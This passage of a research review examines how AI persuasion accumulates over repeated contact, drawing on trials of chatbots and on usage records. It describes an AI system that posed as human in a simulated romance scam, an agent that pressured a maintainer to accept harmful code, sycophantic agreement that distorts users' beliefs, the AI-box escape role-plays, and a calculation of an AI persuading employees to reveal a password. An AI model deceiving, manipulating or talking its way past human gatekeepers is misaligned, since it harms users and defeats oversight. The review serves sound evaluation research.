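When the team contacted the American participants again more than a month later, about a third of the effect on their preferences remained. In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai argue that this answers critics who dismiss the initial shifts as volatile and inconsequential. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the initial shift was "on the order of a couple of percentage points", so the remaining third was less than one point. That could decide a very close election, but only if the chatbot had talked to most of the voters.

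### How repeated conversations could add up

Suppose a person talks to a persuader once a month, each conversation moves them by 10 points, and half of any accumulated shift fades before the next one. They are at 10 points after the first conversation, drop to 5, rise to 15 after the second, drop to 7.5 and rise to 17.5 after the third. The total just after a conversation approaches

limit = g/(1 − r)

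where g is the gain from each conversation and r is the share of the shift that survives until the next. With r = 0.5 the limit is 20 points. If 90 percent fades each month, r is 0.1 and the limit is about 11. This is an illustration rather than a finding, and it assumes that every conversation adds the same 10 points.

The last column of the table shows a different pattern, in which 85 percent of each gain fades within a month and the other 15 percent is permanent.

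| Conversations so far | Half fades | 90 percent fades | 85 percent fades, the rest stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 11 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 11.1 | 13 |
| 6 | 19.7 | 11.1 | 17.5 |
| 12 | 20 | 11.1 | 26.5 |

In the last column, the total grows by 1.5 points with every conversation until it reaches the end of the scale. It is lower than in the column where half fades for the first few months, but higher from the eighth conversation onwards. The total after a year depends heavily on whether a small remainder lasts, which is the hardest thing to measure. Even with thousands of people in the contest's follow-up, it was unclear whether the AI had kept 3 percent of its effect or 26 percent.

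The limits of 20 and 11 points also apply only to monthly conversations. If half of a shift fades in a month, about 2.3 percent fades in a day, so a persuader who gained one point in each daily conversation would approach a total of 44 points. At 10 points a day the formula gives 438, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so the daily gains would have to shrink long before the total got that high. Fading limits what a persuader can achieve in a fixed number of conversations, but it sets no firm limit if the conversations continue, because new ones can replace what fades.

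Gains might also shrink because the AI's later claims would probably be less interesting. The AI in the expert contest made about 37 factual claims per conversation, so twelve conversations on one policy would require over 400. But gains might grow if the persuader learned which objections mattered to a person and returned with better answers. The contest doesn't show which would happen, because persuadees who took part in a study several times discussed a different issue each time. Hackenburg and colleagues name repeated conversations as a priority for future research.

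*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Each of 770 Italian adults talked with the same model about the same topic (climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation) once a week for four weeks. After each conversation, they rated how much it had changed their opinion and how firmly they still held their original arguments. The data are public, so other researchers can check whether the reported changes grew from week to week.

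However, the researchers told the models to point out fallacies and stay on the topic, not to argue for a particular side. The study also had no group without such conversations, so it can't separate the effect of the AI from other changes over the month. People also drop out of long studies. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 finished all four conversations. If those who disliked arguing with a chatbot left first, the remaining participants may have been unusually open to it.

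### A month with a friendly chatbot

Even if repeating the arguments added little, familiarity with the chatbot might make people more willing to accept them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of how people respond to a chatbot that seeks a relationship with them. Researchers from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

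The researchers controlled the model's warmth with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to or subtracted from its internal activity. Adding the full vector made the model chatty and emotional, and led it to claim experiences of its own. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They randomly assigned each person to one of five strengths, and to either personal and emotional topics or debates about British policy. Half-strength warmth produced the most attachment, while full strength put people off. An evaluator who tested only full strength would therefore have underestimated the effect of a milder version.

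In the first session, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had grown tired of the warm models and had begun to like the cold ones more. Yet participants' sadness at ending the conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. About 23 percent of participants became more attached to their model while liking it less.

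The measure closest to persuasion was reliance, which covered wanting to discuss problems with the model, acting on its advice and using its information. Warmth raised reliance by 2.7 points, while talking about personal matters instead of politics raised it by 8.6. The gap between personal and political conversations grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. The same gap in comfort with sharing personal information grew from 4.2 to 9.3. A persuader could use both the reliance and the openness, since people who share more reveal more about what might persuade them. But both measures were self-reported, and Kirk and colleagues didn't test whether participants would accept worse advice in the fourth week than in the first.

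Kirk and colleagues did measure one change of opinion. After a month of daily contact, people who had talked to warm models were 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI is conscious and has feelings than people who had talked to cold models. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation, and the difference was 0.9 points, which was not significant. Kirk and colleagues conclude that this change takes repeated contact, but they did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other. The people who had a single conversation also took their final survey a month later, while the others had just finished their month of daily contact. Some of the gap between the trials may therefore be due to the effect of a single conversation fading, rather than to the effect of repeated contact building up.

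The other large trial measured attachment but not persuasion. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly varied the topics and whether people typed or spoke. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so dependence may have led to longer use rather than the other way round.

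In that trial, people who discussed personal topics became less emotionally dependent than those free to choose any topic. This seems to contradict the British result, but the two trials measured different things. Fang and colleagues asked whether people needed the chatbot and felt distress without it, while the British measure of reliance was mostly about using its advice. People can follow a chatbot's advice without missing the chatbot, so measuring emotional attachment may be a poor substitute for measuring influence.

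Both trials ran for a long time, but participants spent only a modest amount of it talking to the AI. ChatGPT users in the trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month. That is roughly 11 times the median conversation in the expert contest, but a heavy user of a companion chatbot could exceed it in a day. The length of a trial may matter more than the hours of use. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a trial of the companion app Replika, cites evidence that people need about a week of regular contact to form a relationship with a chatbot. If so, the usual ten-minute experiment is too short for a relationship to form.

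### A week of simulated romance fraud

A romance scammer befriends someone online, often for weeks or months, before asking for money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that simulated the trust-building stage with 22 people. Each participant exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. Participants thought both partners were human, but one was an AI system built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The AI system added typing errors and delays, started conversations and denied being an AI. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training in scammers' methods.

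At the end of the week, participants trusted the AI more than the human (p = 0.007). Each partner then asked them to install a harmless app, and 46 percent did so for the AI, compared with 18 percent for the human. If those percentages of the 22 participants stand for ten people and four, the p-value is between 0.03 and 0.18, depending on how many people installed both apps. The AI also recommended a productivity tool while the human recommended a puzzle game, so some people may have just preferred the tool.

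Participants sent 70 to 80 percent of their messages to the AI. In most persuasion studies, the researchers fix or limit how much contact participants have with the persuader, but here a more attentive partner could get more of it. A persuader that is only slightly better in each conversation could therefore gain a large advantage over a month if people keep coming back to it, and fixed-length tests can't detect that advantage.

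Nobody asked participants to install the app on the first day, so the experiment doesn't show that a week of friendship made them more compliant. Gressel and colleagues kept the study to a week to limit emotional attachment, and used the app request in place of a financial one. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew, for reasons the researchers considered unrelated to the study. The result is some evidence that AI can win more trust over a week than briefly trained people can, but little evidence of how AI compares with professional fraudsters who have months.

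### Whether people become easier to persuade

Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) report in *When LLMs Manipulate* that recovery was 28 percent slower after three or more manipulative interactions. Their 120 participants each completed twelve tasks, in some of which a language model appealed to authority, urgency, popularity or altruism. The researchers tracked the effects after 24 hours and one week. On an index of persistence from 0 to 1, appeals to authority scored 0.61 after a week, compared with 0.32 for neutral replies.

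The index is hard to interpret. It comes from a mathematical model of how influence spreads and fades, adapted from models of epidemics, so it isn't the share of an effect that remains. Neutral replies scored 0.32 even though they contained no manipulation to recover from. The 28 percent figure is also puzzling, because in the published equations a positive term for repeated exposure moves people out of the influenced group faster, not more slowly. It is also unclear which participants had fewer than three manipulative interactions, since the twelve tasks were spread over four kinds of manipulation and a neutral condition. These problems make the study's numbers weak evidence that manipulation accumulates.

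*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports a simpler sign of growing acceptance. People discussed news stories with an AI over a month, and the rate at which they agreed with it rose from 20.9 percent at the start to 28.5 percent in the fourth week, while a measure of their independent thinking stayed at about 7 percent. Most of the change may have come early, since the second and fourth weeks didn't differ significantly. This AI was helping people recognise false stories, so they may have had good reason to trust it more. But a persuader could earn trust by being right for a month and then exploit it with one important lie, and a ten-minute test can't measure how well that would work.

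A result from a 14-minute conversation may therefore overstate the effect of months of contact if part of the result comes from novelty and people tire of the persuader, as they did of the warm models. It may also understate the effect if trust grows, or if people reveal more about themselves and the persuader uses that information well.

The AI's lead over humans, which came largely from making more claims per conversation, may also change. Coached debaters would need about eight conversations to make as many claims as the AI made in one. If the people being persuaded remembered earlier conversations well, a human persuader could catch up in number of claims over a month of regular contact, and the lead might shrink. If they forgot most of what they heard, or if the AI was much better at keeping them interested, the lead might grow.

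Researchers could test the effect of familiarity without putting anyone under pressure for months. Half the participants would chat with a model about everyday matters for four weeks, while the other half would have no contact with it. Half of the people in each condition would then have the same persuasive conversation about an ordinary policy, and the rest would have a neutral one for comparison. If final ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points after adjustment, about 800 people in each of the four groups would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point difference in persuasive effect between the two conditions. Only about 1,600 of the 3,200 participants would need to chat for the four weeks, fewer than Kirk and colleagues recruited for their month-long trial.

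## Evidence from outside human experiments: simulated people, records of use and incidents

No ethics board would let a model spend a year pressing vulnerable people towards ruin. Some researchers therefore use language models in place of the people being persuaded, so that nobody is harmed. Others study what has happened outside experiments, using the records of companies that run chatbots and cases where an AI system or a human tried to talk someone into something drastic.

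### Language models as persuadees

In the simplest simulation, a researcher tells a language model to play a person with a certain opinion, lets the persuader talk to it, and asks it to rate that opinion before and after. Each conversation costs very little. The persuader can try a thousand approaches on the same simulated person, who starts afresh each time, and can hold months of daily conversations in hours. This would solve the problems of dose, sample size and ethics if the simulated person responded as a real one would.

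Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tested whether they do. The team collected 255 conversations in which GPT-5 acted as the persuader and Americans took part as persuadees. In most of them, participants rated their agreement at the beginning, after each of GPT-5's messages, and at the end. The team then ran similar conversations with simulated persuadees on 27 statements. It also added a "naive" persuader that offered no arguments and just repeated in every message that the statement was true, or that it was false.

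Bare repetition often persuaded the plain simulations. One simulated person rated the claim that governments should have the right to censor the internet at about 3 out of 100. GPT-5's arguments left the rating at 3, while repetition raised it to 92. Against the plain simulation, the naive persuader ranked second of six, ahead of four current models from leading developers. It ranked first against a version that also had a description of how the relevant beliefs were connected.

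Moore and colleagues built a third simulation around a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs that each have a probability. For example, a higher probability that short videos reduce attention spans raises the probability that social media are making people stupid. A language model splits each of the persuader's messages into separate claims. Each claim raises or lowers the probability of the beliefs it concerns, the network updates the probability of the main statement, and the language model writes a reply. The naive persuader came last against this simulation. The simulation's conversations scored 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for the plain simulation. But a language model judged the conversations, so the scores don't show that a person would behave this way.

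A more direct test compared the simulations with 76 people who had discussed one statement. The average error in matching a person's beliefs was 14.3 points for the network and about 14.5 for both simpler simulations. Using another real person with similar starting beliefs gave an error of 15.1. All three simulations were therefore about as accurate as using another person, including the two that are swayed by repetition alone. Simulations that seem almost equally accurate on ordinary conversations can thus respond very differently to an unusual persuader.

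Small errors also matter more over time. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) paired each of 391 participants with a model that had that person's demographic and personality data. The models failed to predict a person's final opinion without knowing the initial one. Knowing it helped, but the models still drifted away from the human at each step. In the earlier example of monthly conversations that each add 10 points, the total approaches 20 points if half of the accumulated shift survives each month and 50 if 80 percent does. A simulation in which shifts fade slightly too slowly would therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of long exposure.

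Simulated people may also be vulnerable to different kinds of persuasion than real people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models with forum users who had confirmed whether a reply changed their view. The models gave less weight to emotional appeals than the users did, and more to signs of credibility. A simulation with these biases could make a persuader that exploits fear or loneliness look weaker than it is.

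### Checking a simulation beyond the human data

Researchers can check a simulation only against responses they have observed in people. If a future model moved simulated people by 60 points, it might have found an extraordinarily good argument or a quirk of the simulation, like the one that made repetition work. To find out which, researchers would have to test the same approach on real people, and would face all the limits of human experiments again. A small effect would be no easier to interpret, since the simulation may lack a weakness that a strong persuader would exploit in a real person. Training a persuader on simulated people makes the problem worse because it rewards the persuader for finding quirks.

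Engineers rely on some simulations beyond the range they have tested because the laws of mechanics still apply there. Nobody knows whether people under extreme pressure still follow the general rule for revising beliefs that the Bayesian network uses. Moore and colleagues also acknowledge that their model leaves out trust within a relationship and threats to a person's identity. Both seem likely to matter more in a year of contact than in four exchanges.

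Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind raise a more basic objection. They define manipulation as an interaction between two parties that succeeds "only if a human actually changes their view", so it can never succeed within a simulation. A simulation could still predict successful manipulation, as wind tunnel tests predict how an aircraft will fly, so the definition alone doesn't make simulations useless. The bigger problem is that simulations haven't been validated at high doses.

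Simulated users are better suited to testing what a chatbot does. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), some simulated users believe they have a deep relationship with the chatbot, and the script makes them more distressed as the conversation continues. Researchers can see whether the chatbot encourages the belief or questions it. But the script keeps the core belief constant, so the test can't show how far the chatbot would change a real user's mind. OpenAI has also developed simulations of long mental health conversations, according to its *Update on mental health-related work*.

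Simulations could also help with elicitation. A model could try thousands of strategies on simulated people, and researchers could then test the best few on volunteers, leaving out any that might harm the volunteers. This could reveal a larger persuasive effect than guessing at prompts would, but it would not establish an upper limit.

### What developers find in their records

Companies that run chatbots can observe exposure that no experiment could provide. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of mental health emergencies or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI wrote detailed definitions, asked outside clinicians to validate them, and searched its records for matching conversations. For attachment, it looked for signs that users were neglecting their relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

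Anthropic searched 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for cases in which its chatbot, Claude, might have undermined people's judgement (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several measures. One measure was "reality distortion potential", which was severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion. The stronger model also checked for evidence that harm had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written for them.

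| Sign | Rate |
|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania (ChatGPT) | 0.07% of weekly users |
| Heightened emotional attachment (ChatGPT) | 0.15% of weekly users |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs (Claude) | 0.076% of conversations |
| Evidence of distorted beliefs (Claude) | 0.048% of conversations |
| Evidence of actions against the user's own values (Claude) | 0.018% of conversations |

The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude* gives further rates from the same study, including emotional attachment in 1 in 1,200 conversations and dependency in 1 in 2,500. The two companies' figures aren't comparable, because one user can have many conversations in a week.

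Records on this scale can reveal events that experiments would almost certainly miss or fail to distinguish from chance. At Anthropic's rate, about three conversations in a study of 6,000 would show evidence of distorted beliefs. The absolute numbers are also large, since 0.07 percent of 800 million weekly users is about 560,000 people, as Platformer calculated.

A weekly rate doesn't show how many people have such a problem over a year. The yearly figure could be anywhere from 0.07 percent, if the same people show signs every week, to about 3.6 percent (52 times as high), if different people show signs each week.

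Rare signs are also hard to count. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 2,000, false alarms would account for about 0.05 percentage points of the 0.07 percent, unless the company had corrected for them. OpenAI warns that small changes in method can alter its estimates substantially. Even the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

Anthropic reports that its classifier was within one level of human ratings, on a four-level scale, in over 95 percent of cases. A classifier that rated every case "mild" would also be within one level of every human rating except "severe", so the figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier recognises severe cases.

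A count of zero also doesn't establish an upper limit. Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in which someone had evidently made a moral judgement that was not truly their own. With 1.5 million conversations, the rule of three would put the rate below two in a million. But that assumes the classifier would recognise such a judgement, and people rarely write down what they would have valued without the chatbot's advice. Users who act on bad advice may also never return to mention it, so Sharma and colleagues think their counts of actual harm are probably a lower bound.

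### Why the records cannot show how much the chatbot caused

These records have no control group. Some people would have become delusional or withdrawn even without a chatbot, and some may have turned to one because they were already unwell. With a rate of 0.07 percent, ChatGPT could have caused none of the cases or most of them, and it could even have prevented others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that signs of emotional dependence are more common among heavy users, but the dependence may have come first, as it may have in the month-long ChatGPT trial.

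The chatbots usually weren't trying to persuade anyone either. In Anthropic's data, beliefs were most often at risk because Claude enthusiastically agreed with what a user already suspected, and users often asked for more. In experiments on political opinion, by contrast, people seem to change their minds because the AI gives them many facts. These findings are compatible, because most experiments tell the model which side to take, often against the participant's own view, and so rarely test what happens when a model keeps agreeing with someone.

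In both records of use and experiments, people often didn't object to being misled. Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to undermine their judgement. In the experiments, shoppers and people who discussed conspiracy theories also showed little sign of resenting a misleading AI.

But what a company finds also depends on what it looks for. In 2025, Anthropic examined emotional conversations, which made up 2.9 percent of use. Miles McCain, an Anthropic researcher, said in Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) that people often sounded more positive as these conversations went on, and that he was reassured to see no clear negative spirals. However, a person may also sound more positive as a delusion grows. The later study, which McCain co-wrote, found that most groups of conversations with a moderate or severe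 risk of distorted beliefs escalated.

Developers could obtain a control group by giving a model update to a random half of their users first. Anthropic found flattering or overly agreeable behavior in 9 percent of conversations seeking personal guidance, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic then halved the rate for relationship advice between two versions of Claude. With a staggered release of such an update, a company could compare how many people in each half later showed signs of distorted beliefs. The experiment could cover millions of people for months, and it would be easier to justify than deliberately making a model worse. However, it would measure the harm done by too much agreement, not the effect of a model trying to persuade.

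### Cases with very heavy use

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined about 391,000 messages between 19 people and chatbots. The average was about 20,600 messages per person, roughly 1,600 times as many as in a typical conversation in the expert contest. Nine of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine contained discussions of AI sentience. The discussions of sentience are consistent with the month-long trial, in which people who talked to warm models became more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. But the 19 people were included because something had gone wrong, so we can't tell from their cases how often such heavy use leads to delusion.

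*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports, about half from users themselves and half from other people. The median length of use was 12 months in the 64 cases where it was known. The reports described chatbots validating the person's beliefs in 32 percent of cases and challenging them in 2 percent. They mentioned a loss of insight, meaning the person no longer recognised that something was wrong, in 60 percent of the second-hand reports and 22 percent of the first-hand ones. The difference may arise partly because relatives report worse cases, but people who have lost insight are also unlikely to report themselves. A study that relies on users' own accounts could therefore miss many of the people a chatbot has influenced most.

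### One refusal by a software maintainer

In July 2026, an AI agent being tested pressured a real software maintainer to accept harmful code, and the maintainer refused, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Unlike most participants in experiments, the maintainer hadn't volunteered for a study and had something real to lose. The case also shows that an AI system may try to manipulate someone without being told to.

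One refusal is very weak evidence of how skilled the agent was. An agent with a 90 percent chance of success with such people would still fail one time in ten. By the calculation behind the rule of three, a single failure rules out only success rates above 95 percent. The maintainer could also inspect the code instead of relying on what the agent said about it, while somebody deciding whether to trust a new friend or an investment usually has no comparable way to check. Nobody had trained or prompted the agent to be as persuasive as possible. AISI was not reassured by the failures during the test, because in several cases only human vigilance had prevented success.

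Incident records also over-represent failures, because people are more likely to discover an attempt that somebody noticed and resisted than one that worked. If investigators find ten failures and no successes, they still need to know how many successes they could have missed.

### The AI-box role-plays

Human persuaders have sometimes achieved much more than a shift of 16 points on a slider. In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, set out to show that an intelligent enough AI could persuade a person to release it from confinement. In a typed conversation of at least two hours, he played the AI and another person played the gatekeeper who decided whether to release it. The gatekeeper could refuse for any reason, and Yudkowsky could not offer real payment for release. His first two gatekeepers had said that no AI could persuade them, and both let him out.

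He later said that he played three more games for larger sums, won one, lost two and then stopped. His three wins in five games overall are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The players kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can check whether he won through argument, emotional pressure or something specific to the game. For instance, a gatekeeper might have decided that losing would usefully warn the public about AI.

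The games have a severe selection problem, because the gatekeepers came from a small group of people interested in AI who had agreed to take such arguments seriously for two hours, and Yudkowsky decided when to play and when to stop. Releasing an imaginary AI also has much less serious consequences than releasing a real one. Still, the games show that some people who confidently expect to refuse can change their minds within hours, so evaluators shouldn't rely on people's predictions of their own resistance.

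### Fraud and coercive groups

Fraudsters and coercive groups have led people to do things far more harmful to themselves. Victims of romance fraud have given away their savings. In 1978, more than 900 people died at Jonestown, an American religious group's settlement in Guyana, most of them from poison their leader had told them to take. These cases are strong evidence against a low general limit on what people can be led to do, but they don't show what words alone can achieve. Jonestown was isolated and had armed guards, and many of the dead were children who had no choice.

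Such cases also leave out the people who refused. A fraudster who contacts 10,000 people and takes the savings of five has persuaded one in 2,000, and he may be better at finding vulnerable people than at persuading them.

The sociologist Eileen Barker followed more than 1,000 people who had attended residential workshops in Britain run by the Unification Church, a religious movement that critics accused of brainwashing. About nine in ten didn't join, and most of those who did left within two years. People who attend such a workshop are already more interested than average, so the share who joined would have been far lower in the general population. Like the experiments, Barker's results suggest that it's hard to change most people very much and that many changes don't last. They also show that a few people make lasting changes to their lives, which a ten-minute test isn't designed to detect.

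Evaluators can't infer an upper limit for AI from the record of human persuaders either. Even the most successful swindler can maintain only so many close relationships, gets tired, and usually wants something for himself. An AI system could keep up thousands of relationships and spend a year on someone who offered no immediate return. But it can't physically confine people or house them with other believers, so it might influence each person less than a coercive group does.

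### Whether attention limits influence more than skill

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), the Oxford researcher Felix Simon argues that being persuasive is the easy part. He thinks getting people's attention is difficult, and shifting their views once one has it is harder still. Experiments hide the difficulty of getting attention because they pay people to talk to a chatbot.

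Arithmetic supports him on mass campaigns. If 2 percent of a million voters agree to a ten-minute conversation and the AI wins over a tenth of them, it changes 2,000 votes. A model twice as persuasive would change 4,000, and one that persuaded everybody it talked to would change 20,000. That last figure is an upper limit however skilled the model becomes, and persuasion experiments can't provide one.

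Cost estimates support the same conclusion. Simon cites a calculation by Chen and colleagues that AI would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A short conversation with a language model costs very little to generate, so most of that money presumably pays for getting people's attention. Better persuasion would still lower the cost per vote, because a campaign would need to reach fewer people to win each one.

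The limit is much looser for a chatbot that people already use. Users start the conversations with ChatGPT themselves, and some ask it about their relationships, health or beliefs every day. If its operator, or someone who had tampered with the model, wanted to influence these users, they would already have their attention. They would still have to change users' minds without driving them away or being exposed, and the risk of exposure would grow with the number of people they tried to influence.

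Reach matters least when the target is a single decision-maker. An AI seeking a password from a system administrator, or approval from an official, needs only that person's attention, and may already have it if that person works with it every day. An average effect across thousands of volunteers is a poor guide to how that one person would respond. The AI may also have several people to try. If each of 20 employees could hand over the same password, and the AI had a 5 percent chance of persuading each one, its chance of persuading at least one would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent, unless somebody who refused warned the others.
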